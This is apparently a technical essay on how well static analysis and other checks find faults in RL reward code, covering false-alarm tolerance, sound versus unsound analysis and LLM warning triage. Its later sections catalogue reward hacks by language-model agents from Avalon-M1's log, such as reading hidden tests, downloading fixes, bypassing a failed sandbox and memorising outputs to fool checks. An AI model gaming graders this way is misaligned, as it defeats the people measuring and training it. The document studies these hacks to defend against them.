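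In an invented example, a team runs 1,000 checks on its reward code, and 10 of them concern real faults. The tool finds 9 of the 10 but also wrongly flags 5% of the 990 clean checks, or about 50. Only 9 of the roughly 59 warnings, about 15%, are correct, even though the tool correctly passes 95% of the clean checks.

In general, if a share π of the checks concern real faults, and the tool flags a share s of those and a share f of the clean ones, the share of warnings that are right is

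πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

When π is small, f matters far more than s. Finding all 10 faults instead of 9 would raise the share of correct warnings only from 15% to 17%. To reach 90%, the tool could give only one false alarm across the 990 clean checks. On faultier code, with real faults in 100 of the 1,000 checks, 67% of the same tool's warnings would be right. A team may therefore find a tool helpful on the first draft of a reward function but annoying on later drafts, once most of the faults are fixed.

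"False-positive rate" can mean the share of clean checks that a tool flags (5% here) or the share of its warnings that are false (85% here). The limits that software companies have published are for the second.

### What companies have reported

Since 2002, Coverity has sold a tool that looks for faults in source code. *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (Bessey, Block et al., 2010) reports that a false alarm rate above 30% easily causes problems, because people then ignore the tool. The company aimed for less than 20% in its established checks. These figures come from experience with about 700 customers, not from an experiment that varied the number of false alarms.

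The article also describes how users who distrust a tool label its more complicated true warnings as false, which lowers their trust further. The first few warnings matter most, and people may dismiss a tool after three false ones in a row. Some users reject true warnings outright. One programmer wrongly insisted that the C standard lets a program write one element past the end of an array. For years Coverity left out checks for concurrency errors, which arise when parts of a program run at the same time, because these errors were hard to explain to users, though not very hard to find.

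Interviews support the point about explanations. In *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?*, Johnson, Song and colleagues (2013) interviewed 20 developers, most of them from one large company. All 20 thought static analysis tools were worth using. But 14 complained about how the tools present their output, and 19 said warnings often didn't explain what was wrong, why it mattered or what to do instead. Some said they would mind false alarms less if the output were better organised.

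The clearest numbers on how many false alarms developers say they will tolerate come from a survey at Microsoft. For *What Developers Want and Need from Program Analysis*, Christakis and Bird (2016) invited 2,000 randomly chosen developers to take part, and 375 replied. When asked for the largest share of false warnings they would tolerate, 90% accepted 5%, 47% accepted 15% and only 24% accepted 20%. Christakis and Bird advise tool designers to stay below 15–20%, but a tool at 15% would exceed the limit of more than half the respondents. Developers may also respond differently to a real tool than they said they would in the survey.

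The same developers split almost evenly when they had to choose between fewer false alarms (49.3%) and finding more real faults (50.7%). When they ranked the simplifications they least wanted an analyser to make, careless treatment of floating-point numbers came near the bottom. Reward designers would probably put it near the top, so a tool built for the average developer may treat floating-point numbers too carelessly for reward code.

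In *Tricorder*, Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues (2015) describe Google's platform for running analysers on proposed code changes. Google counts a warning as an "effective false positive" if the developer chooses not to act on it. This includes correct warnings that nobody acts on, but excludes mistaken ones that lead someone to make the code clearer.

*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (2018) describes a check that flagged calls passing too many values to a text-formatting function. About once a week, a developer reported the check as wrong because the number of values matched the number of placeholders. The check was right every time, because the function recognised only one kind of placeholder and the developers had used others. The complaints stopped after the team rewrote the check's message to explain this.

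Google's limit on false alarms depends on what a warning interrupts. A check that stops a program from compiling must have no effective false positives, while one that comments during code review may have up to 10%. The article's first author chose the 10% limit "somewhat arbitrarily", though other companies reportedly use a similar figure. Reviewers can click "Please fix" or "Not useful" on each warning. In January 2018 they clicked "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day and "Not useful" about 250 times a day, so under 5% of the clicks were negative. This probably understates the problem, because a developer who ignores a warning clicks neither button, and Google counts an ignored warning as an effective false positive.

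The timing of a warning can matter as much as its accuracy. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano, Fähndrich and colleagues, 2019) describes two ways of using Infer, the company's analyser for mobile and server code. At first Infer ran every night on the whole Android app, and the team assigned 20 to 30 of the issues it found to suitable developers, who fixed almost none. The team then had Infer comment on each code change during review, and developers fixed more than 70% of the issues. The share of false warnings, which the team estimated to be below 20%, was the same in both cases.

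Developers at Facebook explained that a nightly report interrupted what they were doing and often concerned code they no longer worked on. The nightly runs listed old issues and the code reviews only new ones, so the comparison between them was not a controlled experiment. Old issues have also usually survived testing and daily use, which suggests that they do little harm.

The table converts the published limits into the invented example, where the tool finds 9 of 10 faults among 1,000 checks.

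| Share of warnings that are false | Where the figure comes from | Clean checks the tool may flag |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% of Microsoft respondents accept it | 1 in 2,090 |
| 10% | Google's limit during code review | 1 in 990 |
| 15% | 47% of Microsoft respondents accept it | 1 in 620 |
| 20% | Coverity's limit for established checks | 1 in 440 |
| 30% | Coverity's users start to ignore the tool | 1 in 260 |

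A tool that flags one clean check in 20 misses even the loosest of these limits by a factor of about 13.

### How Astrée removed almost all its false alarms

These companies kept false alarms down partly by accepting missed faults. Astrée, the analyser for control software, was by contrast designed to miss none of the run-time errors it targets. In Miné's test on an aircraft program, only 6 alarms remained. The domain for digital filters alone had removed 633, because the program contained many filters and intervals cannot bound their output.

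The percentage of alarms that are correct would be a poor measure of this result. If the program has no faults, every alarm is false and the percentage is zero, however good the analyser is. For a proof, the important measure is the number of alarms a person still has to examine, and six is few enough to investigate one by one.

Several conditions made this possible. Astrée's designers worked on one family of programs. Other software had generated most of the code from engineers' diagrams, so the same patterns recurred thousands of times. The programs did not allocate memory while running or use recursion, and each consisted mainly of one loop that read sensors, computed and wrote outputs. Engineers could state the range of every sensor. When an alarm was false, the designers worked out which fact the analysis had lost and added a way to keep it. This took years of expert work, which was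 worthwhile because the software changed slowly and a fault could bring down an aircraft.

Reward code meets the technical conditions better than most Python programs do. Many reward functions have no recursion and few loops, designers usually know the input ranges, and the same patterns appear repeatedly: distances, thresholds, clipping, squared errors and exponentials of them. The reward terms in Isaac Lab already form a small family with such patterns. A few additions to the analyzer, such as an exact rule for squares and separate analysis of each branch, might remove many of the false alarms for a whole library.

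Few teams could justify spending years on an analyser for a reward that they may change several times a week. Someone would also have to write sound rules for the array libraries and simulators that reward code calls. A laboratory with hundreds of similar tasks might still gain from specialising a tool, since the same work could serve all of them.

### Should an analysis miss faults on purpose?

Coverity's developers deliberately made their tool unsound. It could skip code that caused many false alarms or was hard to analyse, and in extreme cases it could skip whole files. Bessey and colleagues argue that this let them handle the easiest cases first and cover far more code. They say unsoundness was controversial among researchers around 2000 but had since become almost standard in commercial tools.

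In 2015 Benjamin Livshits, Yannis Smaragdakis and others proposed the word "soundiness" for a middle course. A soundy analysis over-approximates most of the language but deliberately ignores a few features that are very hard to handle, such as code that a program generates as it runs. Its developers should state what it leaves out. A fully sound analysis might have to assume that such a feature can change almost any variable, and the resulting alarms would make the useful ones hard to find. In reward code, a soundy tool might assume that `getattr(state, name)` reads only variables named in the settings file. This assumption is reasonable, and reward designers can check it if they know about it.

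The main argument against skipping cases in an analysis is that nobody notices the faults it misses. A mistake in Coverity's early research tool made it ignore most uses of arrays for more than nine months, whereas a mistake that produced false alarms would have drawn complaints within days. Reinforcement learning strengthens this argument, since an agent will exploit any missed fault it finds that increases its reward.

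Another school prefers tools that report only real faults. Its theory, incorrectness logic, which Peter O'Hearn published in 2019, reverses an older one. In the logic that Tony Hoare introduced in 1969, the triple

{P} program {Q}

means that every run that starts in a state satisfying P and finishes does so in a state satisfying Q. Q is therefore an over-approximation of the results. O'Hearn's triple

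[P] program [Q]

means that every result in Q comes from at least one starting state in P. Here Q is an under-approximation.

For the cube reward, let P contain every input in the four ranges. Hoare's triple holds if Q is "the reward is between 0 and 113", since no input gives anything else. O'Hearn's triple fails for this Q, because no input gives a reward of 0. It holds if Q is "the reward is between 110 and 113". With d = 0, e = 0 and h = 0.06, the reward is 110 + v, and v can take any value from 0 to 3. A tool that proves the second triple has shown that rewards above 105 are real results of the function. (On the table they remain impossible, since the designers left d ≥ h out of P.)

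An analyser that uses Hoare's logic must consider every path but may merge paths and lose detail, whereas one that uses O'Hearn's logic may skip paths to save time but must not add impossible results when it describes the rest.

Facebook moved towards tools of this second kind for practical reasons. Distefano and colleagues describe a project to prove that programs have no data races. A data race occurs when two threads use the same memory at once and at least one of them writes to it. Ten months into the project, engineers who were about to convert part of the Android app to several threads asked for help before a proof tool could be ready. The team gave up on proving that races were absent and built a detector. They proved that, under certain assumptions, a theoretical version of the detector reports only real races. The deployed version can still be wrong where the assumptions fail.

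O'Hearn, in *Formal Methods at Scale*, calls his aim "pay as you go" verification, which provides benefits without a large initial investment in specifications and proofs. This suits a reward function that may be discarded next week. But a tool that reports only real faults can still miss faults in the reward, so a lack of warnings doesn't justify starting an expensive training run.

Reward functions are short enough that designers can practically run both a sound analysis and an unsound one. When only the sound analysis raises an alarm, the case is difficult and a person has to examine it.

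### Language models that sort warnings

Some teams now have language models examine the warnings. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, tested this at the Chinese company Tencent on 433 warnings about advertising software. Tencent's reviewers had judged 328 of them false and 105 real. A reviewer needs 10 to 20 minutes per warning, so the false ones alone would take 55 to 109 hours to review.

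The best method first used static analysis to collect the conditions along the path to the suspected fault and then had a language model judge whether the path was possible. It removed 94–98% of the false alarms, depending on the model. Across all the methods in the study, checking a warning took 2 to 110 seconds and cost at most 12 cents. Most methods did best on division by zero, which is encouraging for reward code. They had trouble with long stretches of code and chains of conditions that depend on each other.

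Du and colleagues report that the method kept its recall high, meaning that it dismissed few real faults. Even at 95% recall, it would dismiss about five of the 105. The count also depends on the reviewers' labels, because a model that dismissed a real fault mislabelled as a false alarm would be scored as correct. Two rounds of review make it unlikely that many faults were mislabelled this way.

On harder code, language models dismissed far more real faults. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used 200 warnings about Android device drivers, of which 40 were confirmed faults and 160 were false. When GPT-5.5 made the final decision, it dismissed 11 to 18 of the 40 real faults (27.5–45%), depending on the method.

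For example, human reviewers and an earlier language-model filter both overlooked a fault in audio driver code that looks safe. The code checks that a number is at most 16, then uses it to limit a loop that writes to a 16-element array. The check is insufficient because the number has 64 bits and the next line copies it into a 32-bit variable. The value −(2³² − 17) passes the check because it is negative, but becomes 17 when the copy drops the upper bits, so the loop writes past the end of the array.

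Li and colleagues therefore built a system, EVIDENT, in which the model instead writes a small C program, called a harness, that sets up the conditions around the suspicious code. Frama-C/Eva, an analyser based on abstract interpretation, then checks whether the error can occur in the harness. EVIDENT dismisses a warning only if the analyser rules the error out.

The model can still hide a fault by writing the wrong harness. In the audio example, it might restrict the input to 0 to 16, the range normal use would produce, and the analyser would then correctly find no error. This is the same mistake as assuming a false invariant for a reward. EVIDENT guards against it by giving the relevant numeric inputs the full range of their type and by checking that the harness includes the steps that the original warning says the bad value passes through. These checks catch common mistakes but do not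 prove that the harness covers every dangerous run.

| Final decision (GPT-5.5 in both cases) | False alarms removed | Real faults dismissed | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| language model | more than 102 of 160 | 11 to 18 of 40 | 73–76.5% |
| analyser, on the model's harness | 102 of 160 | 0 of 40 | 71% |

Overall accuracy favours the riskier method. False alarms outnumber real faults four to one, so the extra false alarms this method removes outweigh the dozen real faults it dismisses. If missing a fault does much more harm than raising a false alarm, a team that chose its filter by accuracy would choose the wrong one.

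EVIDENT dismissed none of the 40 confirmed faults, whichever of the four language models it used. That is a small sample, though, and a filter that dismissed 7% of real faults would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of dismissing none of the 40. With GPT-5.5, 98 warnings remained after filtering, and 59% of them were false, about twice the level at which Coverity's users lose patience.

It is just as easy to find a plausible but wrong reason to dismiss a warning about a reward. If a language model read the Lego researchers' assumption that a raised brick must be in the arm's grip, it might well dismiss a warning about the height bonus. It would be safer to have the model propose invariants or build test scenes, and to use a solver or the simulator to check the warning.

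### Which checks could block a training run

None of these studies concerned reward code, so the rest of this section is inference from ordinary software. The two most important differences are that an overlooked fault in a reward may waste a training run that takes days, and that a reward function is short enough for one person to understand a warning about it fairly quickly.

On cost alone, reward designers should tolerate many more false alarms than the developers at Microsoft. If p is the chance that a warning is right, t the cost of examining it and C the cost of a lost run, examining it pays when

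pC > t

Suppose that examining a warning takes 15 minutes and a lost run wastes the equivalent of 50 hours of work. Any warning with more than a 0.5% chance of being right is then worth examining. In the invented example, examining all 59 warnings would take about 15 hours, or 1.6 hours for each real fault. But the formula assumes that people examine the last warning as carefully as the first, and Coverity's experience suggests that they won't.

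A check that blocks work has to be far more accurate than one that only advises. Suppose a team has ten independent blocking checks, each with a 5% chance of raising a false alarm on a correct edit. Together they would block about 40% of correct edits. If the chance were 0.1% per check, they would block about 1%.

False alarms about a reward will often recur. The alarm at 113 for the cube reward returns after every edit until someone supplies the invariant d ≥ h. Recording the invariant is better than suppressing the warning, because a suppressed range warning would not appear if someone later raised the bonus to 100. Developers may be willing to record invariants. In the survey by Christakis and Bird, 79% said they would add at least one kind of formal condition to their code in return for better results.

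The table suggests a role for each kind of check.

| Check | How a warning could be wrong | Role |
|---|---|---|
| infinite or NaN reward during training | it can't, since the value has occurred | block |
| reward above the limit in a state saved from the simulator | the limit is too strict | block |
| grader accepts an answer that people have confirmed is wrong | someone labelled the answer wrongly | block |
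| grader rejects the reference solution | the reference is wrong, which also needs fixing | block |
| symmetry or monotonicity test | the task lacks that property, or rounding crosses a threshold | advise, then block once correct versions pass reliably |
| interval bound above the limit | the largest values never occur together | advise |
| solver's input that nobody has reproduced in the simulator | the state is unreachable | advise |
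| new variable among those the reward reads | the label is false, or the change was intended | advise |
| simulated run with a high return that fails a requirement | the requirement forbids acceptable behaviour | advise |
| language model's opinion of the code | it misread the code | advise |

Before Google's engineers turn a check into a compiler error, they run it on all existing code and fix every case it finds, so that only new mistakes can stop anyone's work. A reward team could do the same with a new advisory check by running it on all current tasks, adding the missing invariants, and making the check blocking once no alarms remain.

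Blocking checks should also give the same answer each time. Coverity banned randomness from its analysis and discouraged time limits, because users lose confidence when results change for no visible reason. A blocking random test can use a fixed seed, while nightly runs try new seeds and save any failing input as a permanent test. The results should list a solver timeout as undecided.

Fast checks fit best when someone edits the reward, since Facebook's developers were most willing to act on warnings while editing code. In the Microsoft survey, 21% of developers wanted results within seconds and another 53% would wait several minutes. Interval bounds and short property tests should meet those limits for a small function. Searches that run the simulator can take all night, as long as they finish before training starts.

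The start of an expensive run is also a good time to require a written reply to every open advisory warning. A team might edit a reward fifty times but start only one large run with it, so the requirement would apply once instead of fifty times. The team can skip it for a ten-minute experiment.

Designers may think the robot can't earn the lifting bonus with the cube upside down, and so ignore a warning that it can. Google's measure counts that warning as an effective false positive, even if it is correct. Enough of these would push the check over a 10% limit, and the team would switch it off. Before doing that, the team should try to reproduce a sample of the ignored warnings in the simulator.

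## Which reward faults these tools can and cannot find

Some reward faults never produce a warning that a team could ignore. Whether a tool can find a fault depends largely on its kind:

- **Numerical error.** The computer's result differs from the formula's, as when a landing simulator recorded an enormous force as zero.
- **Wrong or missing variable.** The code reads a quantity that does not mean what the designers think, such as the height of one face of a Lego brick, or leaves out one that it needs.
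- **Exploitable repetition.** The agent can collect the same reward over and over, as in the boat race.
- **Simulator or grader defect.** The formula is fine, but the program around it supplies false data or accepts a wrong answer.
- **Wrong objective.** The code does exactly what the designers wrote down, and what they wrote down rewards the wrong behaviour.

| Kind of fault | Tool most likely to find it | What the user must supply | What a clean result proves |
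|---|---|---|---|
| numerical error | sound interval analysis | a range for each input | no overflow or invalid operation for inputs in those ranges |
| wrong or missing variable | taint analysis | a list of the variables the reward should read | the code reads nothing else, if the tracker is sound |
| exploitable repetition | round-trip tests or a search for cycles | a way to return to an earlier state | no profitable cycle among those tried, or none in the model |
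| simulator or grader defect | falsification for simulators, differential testing for graders | a requirement, or a stricter grader | nothing beyond the runs or answers tried |
| wrong objective | falsification, or a person watching the best episodes | a separate statement of what counts as success | no episode tried had a high reward and broke that statement |

The boundaries between these kinds of fault are not sharp. The bonus in the upside-down cube example looks like a wrong variable, but it could also be a wrong objective, because the designers rewarded height when they wanted a grip.

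### What developers report

*Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs* (Nikanjam, Morovati and colleagues, 2021), an early study of real bugs, includes no reward faults, although such studies ought to show how common each kind is. It examined 329 questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow and 432 closed issues from the code-hosting site GitHub. It kept 27 faults and sorted them into 11 types, such as exploring too little or forgetting to reset the environment.

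This is partly because of how the team defined a fault. They excluded ordinary programming errors, so a misplaced minus sign would not have counted. When they asked 19 practitioners what the list lacked, three mentioned how a task is defined, including its evaluation metrics and reward function, but the team judged that these were not directly related to faults in the programs.

The same paper introduces DRLinter, a static tool that turns a program into a graph of its main parts and applies rules to find missing or badly configured ones. It caught the faults in all 15 programs with planted faults. The paper's main figures, 75% recall and 100% precision, come from six real programs. Four of these had problems with exploration, one never closed its environment, and one failed to detect the end of an episode, so the figures don't measure how well DRLinter finds reward faults. The evaluation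 also included no correct programs, where a false alarm would matter most.

A later taxonomy, in *μPRL* (Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024), does have a heading for the reward function. It lists 48 types of fault, eight of them under that heading, based on 2,787 forum posts, issues and code changes. Tools could check for two of the eight fairly easily: a shaping potential that is not zero at the end of an episode, and reward and observation wrappers in the wrong order. A third is a reward that does not cover everything the agent might do. A solver could find this if the code lacks a branch, but not if the code returns a default value for the cases nobody thought of. The remaining five are choices that hamper learning: badly weighted terms, rewards that come too rarely, missing rescaling, unnecessary rescaling, and a poor discount factor.

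None of the eight describes an agent exploiting its reward, probably because developers ask for help when training goes badly. Of the 11 real faulty programs that Nikanjam and colleagues list, seven performed badly, two learned unstably and two stopped with an error. A developer whose agent has found an exploit sees a high score and has no obvious reason to post a question.

Thomas and colleagues also derived 15 ways of planting faults to measure how good a set of test scenarios is. Three concern the reward, but their tool implements only the one that changes the discount factor, because the others need separate code for each environment. Nobody has measured how many errors in a reward's arithmetic the tests would catch, either here or for the Scala programs that Varshosaz and colleagues tested.

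Running a static tool on more projects does not help find reward faults if the tool has no rules about rewards. Filip (2026), in *Detection of Code Smells in Reinforcement Learning Applications*, first read ten open-source projects by hand and noted about 69 code smells, signs of poor design that may or may not cause a fault. Three were inconsistent reward calculations. Filip's automatic detector then reported 4,872 smells in 51 projects, but it does not check how the code calculates the reward. Its most relevant rule is against constants typed into the code, and looks for "reward" among other names.

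One smell from the manual phase is doubtful. Filip criticises a driving script for receiving rewards and never processing them, but the agents in that script choose their actions at random and don't learn, so they don't need rewards.

General bug finders find few of the bugs in ordinary code. In *How Many of All Bugs Do We Find?* (2018), Habib and Pradel ran three of them on 594 real bugs in Java programs, and together they found 27, or 4.5%. Most of the missed bugs they examined broke a rule specific to one program, for which the tools had no pattern. The Python security tools that Liu and colleagues tested together found two thirds of the real faults. Many security faults break a rule that is the same in every program, such as keeping outside input away from dangerous functions. A reward fault usually breaks a rule that holds for only one task, so 4.5% is probably the better guide to what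 an off-the-shelf tool will find.

### Avalon-M1's repair log

Exploited faults come to light when someone inspects high scores. The team behind *Avalon-M1* did this throughout a training run with 147 environments for language-model agents. Every one to three days they examined between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions. They looked for:

- events that should never happen, such as a non-finite reward or a second final grade
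- sessions lost to crashes
- signs of cheating in the agents' commands, such as reading the grader's files
- suspicious scores

For the last check, they looked for large clusters of sessions with exactly the same score. They also reconstructed what the agents had submitted in the three best sessions in each environment and checked what each submission really did.

The table lists most of the fault classes behind the 305 fixes and, for each class, the number of environments in which the team fixed at least one fault. An environment can count toward several rows. The last column is this reference's own judgement.

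| Fault | Environments | Could a static tool plausibly have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| the agent sees part of the reference answer or hidden tests | 60 | often, by tracing the answer to the agent's messages |
| crashes and resource limits end the session | 49 | rarely, since most depend on load and memory |
| the environment grades repeat submissions | 48 | yes, with a rule that nothing follows the final grade |
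| wrong grading or impossible tasks | 34 | some, such as swapped arguments and wrong units |
| agents interfere with each other's files and counters | 24 | some, with a detector for data races |
| a constant answer earns much of the score | 16 | no, because it depends on the test cases |
| a program "from scratch" calls an existing tool | 15 | yes, but in the agent's program, not the grader |
| the agent can recover the solution from files, history or the network | 14 | rarely, because the leak is usually in the data |
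| poor reward design, such as more reward for more tool calls | 11 | some, with cost analysis |
| the agent stores the expected outputs in a table | 2 | no |

(The 48 are environments that adopted a shared fix.)

The paper does not report how many faults the team found before training and how many during it, but it does say that many classes first appeared in agents' sessions rather than in code review. Taint analysis might have found some of these faults earlier, because the most widespread class is a flow from secret data to visible text. In the software tasks of SWE-rebench V2, for example, the reply to every failed submission listed the hidden tests by name. Other leaks passed through error messages and metadata, and a taint tracker can follow those only if its models of the libraries are complete.

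The team also came to rely on static checks of the agents' programs. In one task, agents had to write a database server from scratch in Rust, but one submission started a Python server instead. A sandbox should have prevented this, but it had failed to start and the grader ran without it. The team now checks each Rust program when it is built and rejects unsafe code, calls that start other programs, and unapproved libraries. These checks are possible because someone turned "from scratch" into precise rules.

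When one way of getting the solution was blocked, agents often found another. In one audit of OpenSWE, after later versions of the code were removed from the tasks, agents downloaded the project or its fix from GitHub in 24 of 66 sessions. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, while the other 42 averaged 0.05.

### Sorting twenty exploits

Avalon-M1's appendix also works as a public catalogue of specification gaming, and it is probably less selective than the famous anecdotes, which people retell because they are striking. The tally below covers the 20 exploits that its section on reward hacks ties to particular tasks, with one entry where the paper describes the same flaw in several tasks. Some are exploits that agents used, and others are openings that the team found. The sorting is this reference's own judgement, not the paper's. Each exploit goes to the first kind that fits:

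1. numerical error, if rounding, overflow or a special value changed the score
2. exploitable repetition, if the agent could earn more by repeating a step without making progress
3. wrong or missing variable, if the grader read the wrong data or only part of what it was checking
4. simulator or grader defect, if the environment revealed what it should have hidden or let the agent break the task's rules
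5. wrong objective, if the agent kept to the rules and the formula still paid well for bad work

| Kind | Exploits | Count |
|---|---|---|
| numerical error | none | 0 |
| exploitable repetition | none | 0 |
| wrong or missing variable | test runner reads a reward file that the agent can write; proof checker compares the types of definitions but not their contents | 2 |
| simulator or grader defect | hidden test names in feedback; hidden tests in a readable folder; bug stored as an undoable edit; fix in the project's later history; solution on another branch; original source available in a decompiling task; fix downloaded from the network\*; "Rust" server in Python\*; copied Markdown library\*; compiler that calls another compiler\*; version-control program that calls an existing merge tool\*; table of stored compiler outputs\* | 12 |
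| wrong objective | graphics driver that always reports failure; interpreter that always prints "error"; predicting the mean; remembered match results\*; coin-flip verdicts\*; chemical product submitted as its own ingredients\* | 6 |

A star marks the nine exploits that a tool would find only if someone had written the right property for that kind of task. The other 11 each break one of three rules that a team could write once and apply to every task. The rules are that the agent's sandbox and feedback must not contain the solution or the hidden tests, that nothing the agent can write except its answer may affect the score, and that a constant answer should score about zero. A tool that has no such rules and looks only for run-time errors would probably have found none of the 20.

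The two zeros do not show that those kinds are rare. Graders for language models tend to do less arithmetic than robotics rewards, and the log's summary mentions rewards that grew with the number of tool calls but doesn't describe a case. Other people would also sort some exploits differently. When pairs of labellers sorted the posts for Thomas and colleagues, their agreement was only 0.546, where 1 is perfect, and it rose to 0.926 after they met to settle their differences.

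### Why a wrong objective passes

The coin-flip case comes from a task with cryptographic test inputs, some valid and some invalid. For each group of inputs, the grader multiplied the share a of valid inputs that the agent's program handled correctly by the share b of invalid ones:

score = a × b

A program that accepts everything has a = 1 and b = 0, so it earns nothing. A program that flips a coin for each input has a = b = 1/2 and earns a quarter of the marks. In the team's simulation, the coin-flipping program would have scored about 12,200 points, while a partial but genuine implementation scored 1,500. The team now scores tasks of this type with a + b − 1 (Youden's J), which gives 0 to both of these programs and 1 to a perfect one.

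The faulty formula passes every check that starts from the code. Its value lies between 0 and 1, it reads the two shares it should read, and it never falls when either share rises. It would also pass most of the team's standard tests, which run programs that always give the same answer, such as accept or reject, because the formula gives these programs zero reward.

A tool that receives only the reward code cannot determine whether the code rewards the intended task. Suppose two teams have identical reward code for the cube, but one wants the robot to lift the cube and the other wants it turned upside down. The bonus is wrong for the first team and reasonable for the second, yet the tool must give both the same report. A faster solver or a more precise domain would not help, because the intended task is not in the code. Tests that record the code's current outputs have the same weakness,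 and so does a specification that a language model writes after reading the code.

An independent specification can supply the missing information, as the gap under the cube did in the search for undeserved reward. In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) monitored training in 15 environments using objectives separate from the reward. Five experts agreed over three rounds on a "true objective" for each environment, such as energy efficiency for simulated walking robots. One detector flags episodes in which the ratio of reward to true objective is unusual, and another flags a sharp fall in the correlation between the two. Four others check for signs such as odd reward patterns or unusual sequences of actions.

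On 2,156 expert-labelled episodes, the six detectors together had a precision of 78.4% and a recall of 81.7%. The detectors may do worse on a new task because the team tuned their thresholds on the same episodes, using cross-validation, and designed three of the environments to provoke reward hacking.

It is also hard to write a requirement that is independent of the reward. If the Lego researchers had written a separate requirement, they might well have built the same mistaken assumption about height into it. The requirement and the reward would have matched, but both would have been wrong. It may help if the requirement's author has not seen the code.

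A specification can be correct and still too weak. In one of Avalon-M1's tasks, agents had to write a C compiler, and the grader also ran each compiler on altered copies of the test programs to catch agents that had stored the expected outputs. The alterations changed only names and spacing. One agent stored the outputs under keys that ignored both, so its table matched all 518 altered programs. It scored 1,247, while the best genuine compiler scored 289. Deeper alterations, such as extra brackets and constants written in another form, made the table fail on 98.6% of the programs. The team regards generating new test programs for every build as the only complete fix.
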